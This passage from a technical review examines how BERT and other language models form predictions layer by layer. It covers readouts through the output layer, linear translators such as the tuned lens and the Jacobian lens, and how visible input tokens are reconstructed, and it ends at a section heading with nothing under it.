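For the exact word, ten of the fourteen classes lie above the overall average of 5.22. That average includes punctuation, which the breakdown leaves out, and easily guessed commas and full stops may pull it down. The average therefore poorly describes how BERT treats nouns and verbs.

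Aoyama and Schneider suggest that the exact word comes later when there are more words to choose from. English has few determiners and rarely gains new ones, but it has many thousands of nouns and an unlimited supply of names. The distance between the expected layers for the part of speech and the exact word also fits this account. It is only 0.4 of a layer for coordinating conjunctions, where "and", "or" and "but" cover most of the possibilities, and more than 3.5 layers for nouns.

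Numerals and pronouns fit this pattern less well. They are closed classes, meaning their stock of words is fixed, yet the model predicts the exact word about as late as it does for verbs. Numerals may be late because a few digits combine into endless numbers. Among pronouns, subjects came earlier (6.29) than objects (8.08). Aoyama and Schneider first considered agreement with the verb as an explanation for late pronouns, since earlier work had located it in layers 8 and 9, but agreement should matter most for subjects. They then proposed that object pronouns more often refer back to something far away in the sentence, though one of their own examples, discussed below, counts against that.

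#### The test on multiword expressions

If the number of candidates matters, a word should be easier to restore when the words around it leave little choice. Aoyama and Schneider therefore recomputed the expected layers for words inside multiword expressions, which include idioms, noun compounds and combinations of a light verb with a noun. The expected layer for the exact word fell in ten of the fourteen word classes, including from 7.53 to 6.99 for nouns and from 6.76 to 5.96 for pronouns. It rose for the other four, which were determiners, prepositions, numerals and interjections.

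In nine of the fourteen classes, however, BERT tended to predict the part of speech correctly at later layers inside multiword expressions than outside them. This doesn't follow from the account, since fewer candidate words should make the part of speech easier to predict as well. Aoyama and Schneider attribute it to unusual sequences of word classes in some expressions, which a model can predict only by using the words' meanings. In a compound such as "garage doors", a noun stands where English often has an adjective. When BERT got the class of such nouns wrong, its most common mistake at every layer from 2 to 12 was to predict an adjective, which wasn't the case for nouns outside multiword expressions.

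The test gives the account modest support. Many of the shifts are only a few tenths of a layer, and the paper reports no significance tests for them. Multiword expressions may also contain more common words than ordinary text does. "Take a look" and "have a go" use some of the most frequent verbs in English, and BERT might predict those verbs in earlier layers just because they are common.

### Two sentences, layer by layer

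Aoyama and Schneider list the top ten predicted words at three layers for two masked positions. In one sentence, Stephanie's knowledge of the property market "made [MASK] feel secure in our decision to buy when we did", and the masked word is "us". In the other, workers "fixed my [MASK] doors in literally less than an hour", and the masked word is "garage".

| Layer | "made [MASK] feel secure" | "fixed my [MASK] doors" |
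|---|---|---|
| 3 | to, a, him, me, them, her, the, us, one, people | own, new, prison, personal, old, back, hospital, private, usual, current |
| 6 | him, me, her, them, us, to, people, everyone, it, you | own, private, bedroom, parking, damn, front, hotel, hospital, office, kitchen |
| 12 | us, her, me, we, them, everyone, our, him, it, stephanie | car, garage, front, apartment, bedroom, office, cell, back, truck, elevator |

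The first list, from layer 3, is already mostly words for people. Its top entry, "to", suits the common phrase "made to feel" but not this sentence, which needs an object. By layer 6, nine of the ten words are grammatical in the gap. The top word, "him", is the right part of speech but the wrong grammatical person. "Us" moves from eighth place to fifth and reaches first only at layer 11.

The final list is no more grammatical than the one from layer 6. It includes "we" and "our", which are ungrammatical in this gap. The upper layers have added the connection to the buyers, whom the sentence elsewhere calls "we" and "our". Both words are fairly close to the gap, so distance alone can't explain why object pronouns come late. Choosing between "us" and "her" requires working out who felt secure, which may take more layers.

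The second sentence doesn't follow the usual order, because the part of speech at the mask depends on the meaning. The top word at layers 3 and 6 is "own", presumably because "my own" is a common pair, and it counts as a wrong part of speech. A noun becomes the top word somewhere in the upper half of the layers, once the model has determined what sort of doors a customer might have repaired.

The example also shows how much a score based on the top word can miss. Below "own", the list from layer 6 contains "bedroom", "parking", "hotel", "hospital", "office" and "kitchen". Nearly all are places with doors, but none count toward the layer's score. At layer 12, "garage" ranks second to "car", so by the study's count BERT never restores "garage".

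### Early words may be lucky guesses

Research on left-to-right models offers a different explanation for the early determiners. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* traced predictions through Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, using a learned translator to read the earlier layers. When the model's final prediction was a determiner, that word first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

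Aoyama and Schneider found the same order in BERT, but the explanation is word frequency. The ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, and about a third after the last. When a model has little context, its best guess is a common word, which is often right when the answer is a determiner. To check whether the translator was responsible, the researchers retrained it so that the most frequent token had a thousandth of its usual influence, but that token still dominated the early layers.

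BERT's early layers could predict determiners correctly in the same way, particularly as its output layer favours common words whatever the hidden state. Aoyama and Schneider's scores can't rule this out, because they group the gaps by the original word and ignore false positives. If the early layers predicted "the" at every gap, they would restore every "the" in the corpus, and determiners would have a very low expected layer. Counting how often each layer predicts "the" where a noun belongs would help to show whether it is using the context or predicting "the" by default.

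The two example sentences suggest that luck is only part of it. "To", "a" and "the" are all on the first list at layer 3, but none is on the second, where "my" makes them unlikely. So by layer 3 BERT is already using the neighbouring words.

### What a low score can mean

Aoyama and Schneider's main caution is that training prepares only the last layer's hidden state for the output layer, so a low score at layer 4 may mean that the information is missing or merely that the output layer can't decode it. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) shows that the second can happen. It used a fitted linear map to recover over a quarter of a 24-layer BERT's final predictions from layer 3 onwards, where the unchanged output layer recovered almost none.

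Unreadable layers have a low $S_l$, which raises the expected layer. The 7.53 for nouns is therefore better taken as the point where the noun becomes readable through the output layer, which may be later than the point where BERT has determined it. The order of the classes would still hold if all words were equally hard to read. But the output layer's biases may make common words readable sooner, in which case part of the gap between determiners and nouns would come from the readout.

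Methods that don't use the output layer also find grammar early in BERT. *Derivational Probing* (2025) used the expected layer with trained classifiers on both sizes of BERT, and found that subjects, objects and prepositional phrases appeared in lower layers than the structure of the whole sentence. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn found their pattern without training a classifier, by comparing the lengths and directions of the vectors in a text. In early layers, function words such as "the" and "was" stood out because other vectors that pointed the same way tended to be short. When they set the strongest of the vectors that stood out to zero in the early layers of BERT, accuracy at labelling parts of speech fell from 91% to below 10%, while performance on tasks that depend on meaning held up.

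*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained classifiers on 25 models, including BERT, to recover a visible word's dictionary form. Linear classifiers were right 80 to 100% of the time in the first layers and less often in later ones. Masked positions follow a different course because the input doesn't contain the word, so the model has to build it up from context.

### Newer encoders

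These results are for BERT, a model from 2018. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment for ModernBERT, its best-known update, and the numbers wouldn't carry over directly. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports that ModernBERT has 22 layers in the base size and 28 in the large one, so if every layer improved the prediction equally, the expected layer would be 11.5 or 14.5. ModernBERT also alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to nearby tokens. Predictions that depend on distant context might therefore improve in steps, though this is a guess. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) predicted parts of speech from geometric properties of ModernBERT's layers with 39% accuracy, against 18% for shuffled data. The hidden states evidently contain some information about grammar, but this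 result doesn't show what any layer would predict at a masked position.

The closest recent counterpart is *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study of protein models, several of which learn by filling masked positions in a chain of amino acids, much as BERT does with words. The study masked 15% of the positions in 40 proteins, read every layer with a learned translator, and measured how often the top choice at each layer matched the model's final choice. Across the model families, agreement was often already fairly high in early layers, and later layers mostly adjusted the probabilities. In the larger versions of ESM2, a widely used masked model, the top choice was less settled before the last layers, where agreement rose most clearly.

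A layer can agree with the final prediction more easily when there are about 20 amino acids to choose from than when there are 30,000 tokens, and the final prediction may itself be wrong. In a second test, Siji and colleagues applied each model's unchanged output layer at every depth and checked how well its scores for mutations matched the effects measured in 217 sets of laboratory experiments. The larger ESM2 models did well by the middle layers and improved little after that. In ESM3, which also takes protein structure as input, the scores barely improved over the first 60% of the layers. The depth at which good predictions appear can therefore differ a great deal, even among models that all learn by filling masks.

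For text, the closest recent evidence comes from a diffusion language model. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the model's early layers could predict little of the finished text and that its late layers could predict much more.

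## Do early layers lack a prediction, or can the output layer not read it?

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports low scores for early layers, but its experiment fed every hidden state to the model's own output layer without converting it first. Like Aoyama and Schneider's scores for BERT, these scores don't show whether the early layers lack the information or the output layer can't read it. One way to find out is to train a translator for each layer, which converts its hidden states into the form the output layer expects, and see whether the predictions improve.

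### The same content in another direction

The output layer recognises tokens by direction. In the earlier worked example, the vector (1, 0.5) put "Paris" first because it points mostly towards that word's embedding, (2, 0). Suppose an earlier layer stores exactly the same content turned by a quarter of a circle, as (−0.5, 1). The unchanged output layer now gives "Paris" a logit of −1, "London" 0.5 and "the" 2, so the ranking is upside down. Nothing is missing from the vector, though, because the matrix

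$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns (−0.5, 1) back into (1, 0.5), and "Paris" comes first again.

Real networks can turn their vectors like this to some extent. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that directions in the running sum have no fixed meaning throughout the network. A layer can put a concept in any direction that the next layers can use, and the concept only has to line up with the output layer towards the end. Each layer only adds to the existing vector, but it can change the vector's direction by cancelling a component in one direction and adding it in another.

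*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured this drift in Pythia 12B, a left-to-right model. The researchers computed each layer's covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. The matrices were less similar when the layers were further apart, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those before it. To see the gradual drift, the researchers had to remove two of the model's thousands of dimensions, whose extreme values from layer 4 on had hidden it.

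Besides drift, a missing constant can also cause problems. If the remaining layers add roughly the same vector for every text, an early hidden state lacks that vector, and the output layer receives something unlike its usual input. Adding a fixed offset can correct for this, but correcting for a change of direction requires a matrix.

### A matrix fitted by regression

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Din and colleagues fitted one matrix for each layer by linear regression. The matrix for layer $l$ minimises

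$$\sum_{s \in \mathcal{T}} \left\lVert A\,h_s^{l} - h_s^{L} \right\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of training sentences, $h_s^{l}$ is the hidden state at one position of sentence $s$ after layer $l$, and $L$ is the last layer. The matrix therefore turns each early hidden state into an estimate of the last one, and the model's output layer converts the estimate into a ranked list as usual.

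The BERT experiment used the 24-layer model, with 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia for fitting and 3,000 for testing. Each sentence had one randomly chosen token replaced with [MASK], and the experiment kept only the hidden states at that position. Each matrix has just over a million numbers (1,024 × 1,024), but regression fits its rows separately, so there are about nine sentences for every unknown in a row. The same matrix is used for every sentence. It converts one hidden state at a time and, unlike attention, can't collect information from other positions.

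Din and colleagues first compared the estimates with the real hidden states using the coefficient of determination, $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one no better than the average. In both GPT-2 and BERT, the matrices did better than copying the earlier hidden state. Copying failed completely between most pairs of layers in BERT, which suggests that every layer changes the vector substantially. BERT's rescaling after each addition may contribute to this.

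Two further measures concern the words. Precision@k is the share of cases in which the readout's top token is among the top $k$ tokens of the model's final list. Precision@1 is thus the same as agreement. Surprisal is

$$-\log p_L(\hat{v}_l)$$

where $\hat{v}_l$ is the readout's top token at layer $l$ and $p_L$ the model's final probability for it. With natural logarithms, a token with a final probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with 0.1% has 6.9. This distinguishes a near miss from a word that the model finally considers absurd, which agreement alone doesn't. Neither measure takes account of the original word, so reproducing a wrong answer by BERT counts as a success.

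### What the matrix recovered from BERT

In the first ten layers, precision was 8% to 52% with the matrix, depending on the layer and on whether $k$ was 1, 5 or 10. With the unchanged output layer, it was close to zero for all three values of $k$. Much of the apparent lack of predictions in BERT's early layers was therefore due to the output layer being unable to read them. But at layer 3 the matrix still missed most of the final predictions, so the early hidden states were not just the final predictions in another format.

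Din and colleagues also checked whether the words made sense in context. They took 50 sentences from news articles and looked at each method's top five tokens at the input and after each of the 24 layers, which gave 1,250 pairs of lists. With the matrix, 85.4% of the words fitted the context, compared with 52.8% without it. The unchanged output layer gave more fitting words than the matrix in fewer than 4.3% of cases. The 52.8% includes the late layers, where the two methods converge, and a word only had to be grammatically plausible to count as fitting. These two facts help explain why the figure is so high when the unchanged output layer's precision was near zero in the first ten layers.

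One of the sentences was "aldridge had shoulder surgery in [MASK]." These are the top five tokens:

| Layer | Unchanged output layer | With matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fellowship, employment, agreement, ##ostal, ##com | time, it, her, them, work |
| 12 | cyclist, emergencies, seniors, cycling, pennsylvania | 2009, 2008, 2010, 2006, 2007 |
| 24 | september, november, december, august, july | (the same, as no conversion is needed) |

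With the matrix, the list goes from words that often follow "in" to years and finally to months. By layer 12 the hidden state evidently encodes that a date belongs in the gap. This does not raise Precision@1 or Precision@5, because none of the years is among the final top five.

The unchanged lists look like a fault in the readout, because two unrelated sentences share some odd words. In a second example, "on your next view you will be asked to [MASK] continue reading.", the list from layer 4 also contains "fellowship" and "##com", and the one from layer 12 again contains "seniors". With the matrix, layer 4 gives "be", "get", "go", "help" and "have" for this sentence, all verbs that could follow "to", and the list from layer 12 includes "please", BERT's final choice.

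Din and colleagues also fitted matrices on Wikipedia and tested them on news sentences, and vice versa. BERT's Precision@1 changed by about 1% or less relative to its original value, while GPT-2's fell by 5.5% and 8% in the two tests. BERT's matrices therefore don't seem to depend on the topics or style of one collection.

The results are less encouraging for early exit, which saves computation by stopping the model once the top token in the readout is far enough ahead of the second. While keeping 95% agreement with BERT's full output, the model could skip an average of 4.8 of its 24 layers with the matrix, compared with 3.5 with the unchanged output layer. A good guess is often available early, but an answer that can safely replace the final one takes about 19 layers on average.

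### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues developed a similar translator at about the same time and called it the tuned lens. It adds an offset $b_l$ to the matrix:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

The main difference lies in the training. Din and colleagues' regression tries to reproduce all 1,024 numbers of the final hidden state, including any that hardly affect the predicted words. Belrose and colleagues trained their translators on the final probabilities instead, by minimising

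$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_L \,\Vert\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^l)\big)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ compares the two lists of probabilities, so an error in the hidden state matters only if it changes those probabilities. Each translator starts as the identity map and trains for 250 steps, with about 262,000 tokens per step and 65 million in total. Training a full set took less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. Regression needs much less computing, and Din and colleagues left comparing the two methods' accuracy to future work.

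The unchanged output layer works badly on some of the models that Belrose and colleagues studied. On one passage, it gave no meaningful predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token at more than half of the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the unchanged output layer was also biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities at most layers diverged from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model diverged from each other by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens greatly reduced this bias.

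These tests all used left-to-right models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, OPT, Pythia and BLOOM families, with up to 20 billion parameters. Belrose and colleagues also designed the tuned lens mainly for networks that normalise as GPT-2 does, not as BERT does. The formula can still be applied to BERT, but their measurements don't show how well it would work. The direct evidence for BERT is Din and colleagues' regression.

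Later work on smaller translators also used left-to-right models. In *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions*, Seshadri (2024) replaced each of Din and colleagues' matrices with two narrow ones that compress the hidden state to 1% of its dimensions and then expand it again. With a normalisation step in front, these translators needed 97% fewer parameters and beat the unchanged output layer in at least the first half of GPT-2-XL, Phi3-Mini and Llama2-7B. In Phi3-Mini, only 30 numbers passed through the bottleneck. A coarse summary of the hidden state is evidently enough for part of the gain, though the full matrices did better in every model. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) addresses the same size problem for translators that read the separate parts of each layer, a full set of which can approach half the size of the model.

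*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) restricted the translator differently, letting it rescale and shift each number separately but not mix them, so it couldn't undo the quarter turn in the example above. This translator made the readouts slightly worse in four of six models, so different scales and offsets don't explain everything that the unchanged output layer misses. The translator reduced the error by a larger percentage in later layers, and the paper concluded that the mismatch grows with depth. The mismatch in later layers may instead be simpler, so that rescaling and shifting can repair more of it.

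### Does a translator show a guess or make one?

A translator can improve a readout by converting a prediction already in the hidden state into a form the output layer can read, or by learning to infer the prediction from other information. After layer 6 of BERT, the hidden state at the gap in "The capital of Alabama is [MASK]." might contain "capital" and "Alabama" but not yet "Montgomery", which a later layer would supply. A translator that had learned to infer "Montgomery" from "capital" and "Alabama" would rank it first, and the reader would wrongly conclude that BERT had predicted the city by layer 6.

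In principle, a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can act as a lookup table, because it can map up to 1,024 linearly independent vectors to any targets.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports signs of such inference in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues used prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. In one, the answer "red" depends on first identifying Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the network's depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The unchanged output layer produced fragments such as "vah" when applied to earlier layers, and gave "Mars" and "red" only for later ones.

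Across six sets of such prompts, the tuned lens recovered the intermediate words less well than either of the others. It found almost none when the next token was only a full stop or a line break. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as "too good at its job". In their account, it uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then gives the most likely token of that kind. BERT's list of years at layer 12 would also fit this description. The hidden state may encode only that a date is needed, with the matrix filling in common dates.

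The Jacobian lens avoids training on the output. Its matrix is an average of derivatives,

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_{t}^{l}}\right]$$

taken over many prompts, over positions $t$ and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. It measures how a small change in the hidden state at layer $l$ affects the final hidden states on average. If $J_l$ changes nothing, this is simply the logit lens. As a predictor of the model's next token, the Jacobian lens was worse than the unchanged output layer through most of the network, while the tuned lens was the best at every depth. The best predictor of the output was thus the worst at revealing the steps on the way to it.

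#### When the offset does the work

Gurnee and colleagues also found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix changed almost nothing. The lens's whole advantage over the unchanged output layer came from its offset, which is the same for every text. This fits the earlier finding for Pythia that the tuned lens mostly ranks very common words first in early layers. An offset that makes common words more likely improves the average score without revealing anything about the sentence.

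Din and colleagues' translator has no offset in its formula, but in BERT its matrix can produce one. Each number in a hidden state leaves a layer as $h_i = \gamma_i \hat{x}_i + \beta_i$, where $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned constants and the $\hat{x}_i$ add up to zero. It follows that

$$\sum_i \frac{h_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i} = c$$

for every text and position. As long as $c$ and the $\gamma_i$ aren't zero, the weighted sum with weights $1/(c\gamma_i)$ always equals 1, and a matrix can multiply this constant 1 by any vector it needs to add. Some of the gain in BERT may therefore come from a fixed push towards common words. This would help Precision@10 in particular, because a word like "the" is among the ten likeliest at many gaps.

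The two example sentences show that this isn't the whole explanation. The lists from layer 4 suit the words before the gap, with nouns and pronouns after "in" and verbs after "to", whereas a constant push would favour the same words in both sentences. Precision at the input serves as a baseline. The vector at a gap there encodes only the mask and its position, so any precision the matrix achieves can't come from the other words in the sentence.

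#### Replies

Belrose and colleagues argue that their training doesn't reward the translator for learning more than the model has learned, because the translator is trained to match the model's output rather than the correct answer. This answers the usual objection to trained classifiers, but it doesn't rule out the Alabama case, where the translator would learn something that the model computes later.

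The size of the training set matters more for BERT. Nine thousand random sentences contain few examples of any particular fact, so Din and colleagues' matrix had little opportunity to memorise state capitals, but it could easily have learned general patterns, such as that dates often follow "in". This makes the suspicion weaker for rare, specific words than for common members of a category. The tuned lens was trained on 65 million tokens, so it had more opportunity to learn specific associations.

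Translators' readouts sometimes differ from the model's final output in ways that suggest they do more than anticipate it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma models sequences from an artificial random process whose true next-token probabilities the researchers could calculate. Tuned-lens readouts from early to middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the models' final outputs were. The translators were not trained on the true probabilities, so the researchers concluded that the earlier layers already held a better prediction, which later layers made slightly worse. A translator that only toned down an overconfident output might produce a similar result, but separate probes found the relevant information in the same layers, which makes the researchers' explanation more likely.

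Belrose and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models a few worked examples with wrong answers. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked a little before the middle of the network and fell to chance by the last layer. A translator that only anticipated the final answer would have done as badly at the earlier layer as at the last. Early readouts often differ from the output on ordinary text too. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that about 80% of the common words that the tuned lens ranked first after layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B were no longer first at the end. Results from interventions that don't involve the lens partly match its readouts, including on the layer where Pythia-6.9B moves from collecting possible answers to choosing among them.

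The alternatives also have problems. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, describes an attempt to use the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, a model of BERT's generation. Leaving out the first positions of each text when computing the matrix improved the median rank of the target words in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the lens still failed on all 11 test items. The unchanged output layer ranked the targets about a hundred times better. One version of the lens seemed to succeed on another measure, but its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ever ranked first across 60 prompts. Counting the different top tokens is an easy way to check any translator for this problem.

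The objection therefore limits what a translated readout can show. Din and colleagues' result shows that a linear map can often predict BERT's final word from its early hidden states. It doesn't settle whether BERT has already computed that word at that layer, though the case that it has is stronger when the word is more specific and the map was trained on fewer examples.

### Why BERT-base appears to rise more smoothly

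The near-zero precision in the first ten layers of the 24-layer BERT seems to conflict with Aoyama and Schneider's results. They also used the unchanged output layer, and found that exact-word accuracy in the 12-layer BERT-base rose fairly steadily from the bottom layer to the top. The two studies differ in the target, the text and the model.

Aoyama and Schneider counted how often a readout restored the original word, while Din and colleagues counted how often it matched BERT's final output. The second measure can rise at later layers than the first because it also counts matches to wrong final answers. When BERT's final answer is wrong, several candidates often have similar scores, and the leading one may change in the last few layers.

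But scoring layers against BERT's final output instead of the original word can hardly explain scores near zero. When BERT's final answer is correct, the two targets are the same word. A layer that almost never matches the output could therefore restore many original words only by being right where the last layer is wrong, which presumably happens rarely.

The second form of the expected layer, which adds up the share of the total gain still missing at each layer, allows a rough comparison. If almost all of the gain is missing in the first ten layers of a 24-layer model, those layers alone add about 10 to the sum, or 42% of the model's depth. BERT-base's expected layer for the exact word was 5.22 out of 12, or 44%. The larger model would therefore have a later expected layer than BERT-base, relative to its depth, unless its readouts were almost perfect from layer 11 on, which the early-exit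 results make very unlikely.

The remaining possible causes are the text and the model. The text is an unlikely cause because, although reviews differ from Wikipedia, Din and colleagues got nearly the same scores on Wikipedia and news. They also compared BERT-base with the larger BERT, using the same target and plotting the scores against relative depth. The matrix did much better than the unchanged output layer in both models, but their curves didn't coincide, whereas the curves for four sizes of GPT-2 largely overlapped. Something about the model itself therefore affects how readable its layers are. It may be size, but with only two BERT models it could also be an accident of training, since models from two training runs need not store content in the same directions.

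These findings mostly don't conflict. Aoyama and Schneider's curve shows at which layers words become readable in BERT-base without a translator, and it isn't invalidated because the same method fails in the larger BERT. Nobody seems to have fitted translators for BERT-base and scored them on the original words by word class. Doing so would show how much of the gap between determiners and nouns comes from the readout.

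### Translators for masked and diffusion models

Nobody appears to have published a translator for masked or diffusion language models of text in 2025 or 2026. The nearest examples come from Siji and colleagues, who applied the tuned lens to masked protein models such as ESM2 and to DPLM, a diffusion model for proteins, so the method works outside left-to-right models. In ESM2, the divergence from the final probabilities fell only slowly with depth. Here too, it is unclear how much the translator itself contributes, especially since there are only about 20 amino acids and an offset towards the most common one will quite often give the right answer.

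Researchers studying text diffusion models have used the models' own output layers instead. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does so for LLaDA and Dream, another diffusion model of similar size, but only in the upper half of each network, where a mismatch should matter less. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* covers intermediate layers and excludes the mask token before picking the top candidate. Otherwise, the readout might return the mask token, much as BLOOM's readouts often returned the input token.

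Some diffusion models are hard to read simply because the readout omits an input that the output layer needs. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared readouts from four diffusion models. MDLM, a small model, has an output layer that also needs the noise level, and a readout without it reached at most 8% agreement. The maximum was 72% for SEDD, a small model with a different training objective, 93% for Dream and 100% for LLaDA. At positions where the token was already visible, the study also reports more than 80% agreement for MDLM from the middle layers onward, apparently with the noise level supplied. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence about what MDLM's hidden states contain, and the remedy is to supply the missing input rather than train a translator.

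## What does the readout show at a word the model can already see?

BERT must infer a masked word from context, but it receives a visible word as input, so a readout at a visible position could show either a copy of that word or the word BERT would predict there. The difference matters because most text that people give BERT contains no masks. Kao and colleagues, apparently the first to read BERT's layers this way, found that the readout mostly showed copies of the input.

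### Recovering a sentence from every layer

Kao and colleagues ran unmasked sentences through several sizes of BERT and of ALBERT, a related model whose layers all share one set of weights. They applied each model's unchanged output layer to every hidden state and counted how often the top token was the input token. On sentences from film reviews, the two matched more than 80% of the time at the intermediate layers of most models, and two other collections of text gave similar results. They matched less often for the embeddings that enter the first layer, and much less often in BERT-large, the 24-layer model, especially in its early layers.

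One of the review sentences was "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements." The readouts suggest that BERT splits "bittersweet" into "bitter", "##sw" and "##eet", which gives the sentence 13 tokens. The table lists every position where the top token in a 12-layer BERT differed from the input.

| Layer | Wrong tokens in the readout |
|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | "##nington" for "it", "##me" for the apostrophe, "##trix" for "and", "##fine" for "of" |
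| 1 | "##me" for the apostrophe, "##ckle" for "and", a comma for the full stop |
| 4 | "was" for the apostrophe, "##con" for "bitter" |
| 7 | "was" for both the apostrophe and the "s" |
| 9 | none |
| 10 | "soul" for "##sw" |
| 11 | "album" for "it", "soul" for "##sw" |
| 12 | a full stop for "it", "sad" for "bitter", "##s" for "##sw" |

The top tokens at layer 12 join to form ".'s a sadseet and lyrical mix of elements." The words "lyrical", "mix" and "elements" appear at every layer. The main error from layer 3 to layer 7 is "was" in place of the apostrophe, and layers 8 and 9 reproduce the sentence exactly.

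The errors in the last three layers are different. At layer 11, "album" replaces "it", and an album could plausibly be called lyrical. At layer 12, "sad" replaces "bitter". Both look like predictions from the context, though the full stop that replaces "it" at layer 12 doesn't. The layer 12 readout is BERT's own output, so its three wrong tokens can't come from applying the output layer to a kind of vector it wasn't trained on.

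### Why the word stays readable

Since each layer only adds to the running sum, through what is called a skip connection, one might expect the input word to survive simply because nothing removes it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of a vector each attention step preserves. They split the result of the step, including the addition and the normalisation, into a part from the position's own vector and a part from all other positions. They then compared the lengths of the two parts:

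$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \mathrm{context}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \mathrm{context}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

In BERT-base, the context's share $r_i$ averaged 18.8% on Wikipedia text, whereas earlier work had assumed about 50%. So each attention step mostly preserves the existing hidden state.

Kao and colleagues argue that skip connections can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-large has them too, along with the same kind of normalisation, yet far fewer input words can be read from its early layers. Kobayashi and colleagues' figures strengthen this argument, because they show that BERT-large mixes in less from other positions than BERT-base does (the context's share is only 15%), even though its input words are harder to read.

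Most likely, the word is still in BERT-large's early vectors, but in a form that the output layer can't decode. The feed-forward networks, which Kobayashi and colleagues left out of their measure, can change a vector's direction without adding anything from other words. Din and colleagues' near-zero scores at masked positions also came from the first ten layers of the 24-layer BERT. Visible words are therefore useful for checking a readout. If it fails at a visible word in layer 2, the readout is probably at fault, because the answer is almost certainly in the vector, whereas at a masked position the model may not have found the answer yet.

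#### Running layers twice

If neighbouring layers produce similar vectors, running a layer twice should do little harm. Kao and colleagues tested this by copying the first few layers of BERT and inserting each copy directly after its original, without further training. This let them extend the 12-layer model to 24 layers. ALBERT reuses one shared layer, so they only had to apply it more times. In most models, the last layer still returned most of the input, and ALBERT-large recovered about 80% of the tokens at 50 layers. The exception was ALBERT-xxlarge, the largest ALBERT model.

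After further training on specific tasks, some of the deeper models scored about one point higher than the originals on a question-answering test and 0.6 points higher on a test of logical inference. They scored hardly any higher on film reviews.

Kao and colleagues concluded that duplication may leave a model's behaviour unchanged. But recovering the input is a lenient test of this, because a copied layer that did nothing would pass it. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) used a harder test in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, scoring BERT-large on language tasks after changing its middle layers. Skipping some of these layers, or running them in reverse or random order, lowered the scores gradually. Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage. Kao and colleagues, by contrast, had kept every original layer and only added copies.

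Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a common format but do different work. Their BERT scores call for some caution because the standard procedure trains the model on each task, which lets it adapt to its new arrangement. Still, their results fit the review sentence, where the readout barely changes over several layers that may be doing a lot of processing.

### Does the model lose the word and restore it?

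Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, reported results that look quite different. They trained three six-layer networks with the same architecture on the same data: a masked language model, a left-to-right model and a translation model. At each layer they estimated the mutual information between a token and its hidden state, which measures how much the hidden state reveals about the token.

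Calculating this directly for vectors of 512 numbers isn't practical. Voita and colleagues therefore took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted their hidden states into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors. With $T$ for the token and $C$ for the cluster, the mutual information is

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose the only tokens are "is" and "was", and they are equally common. If each cluster contains only one of them, the cluster identifies the token, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If each cluster is 90% one token and 10% the other, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If every cluster is an even mixture, it is zero.

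In the left-to-right model, this information fell from layer to layer, as expected of a model that has to predict the next token. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the fall context encoding and the recovery token reconstruction. They also checked the pattern without clusters. They took occurrences of 100 words, added similar words that a model might confuse with them, and counted how often a hidden state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The curve had much the same shape.

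They also replaced some input tokens with random ones. At those positions, information about the random token fell with depth while information about the original token rose. The upper layers can therefore override a visible word that doesn't belong in the text.

#### Where the recovery comes from

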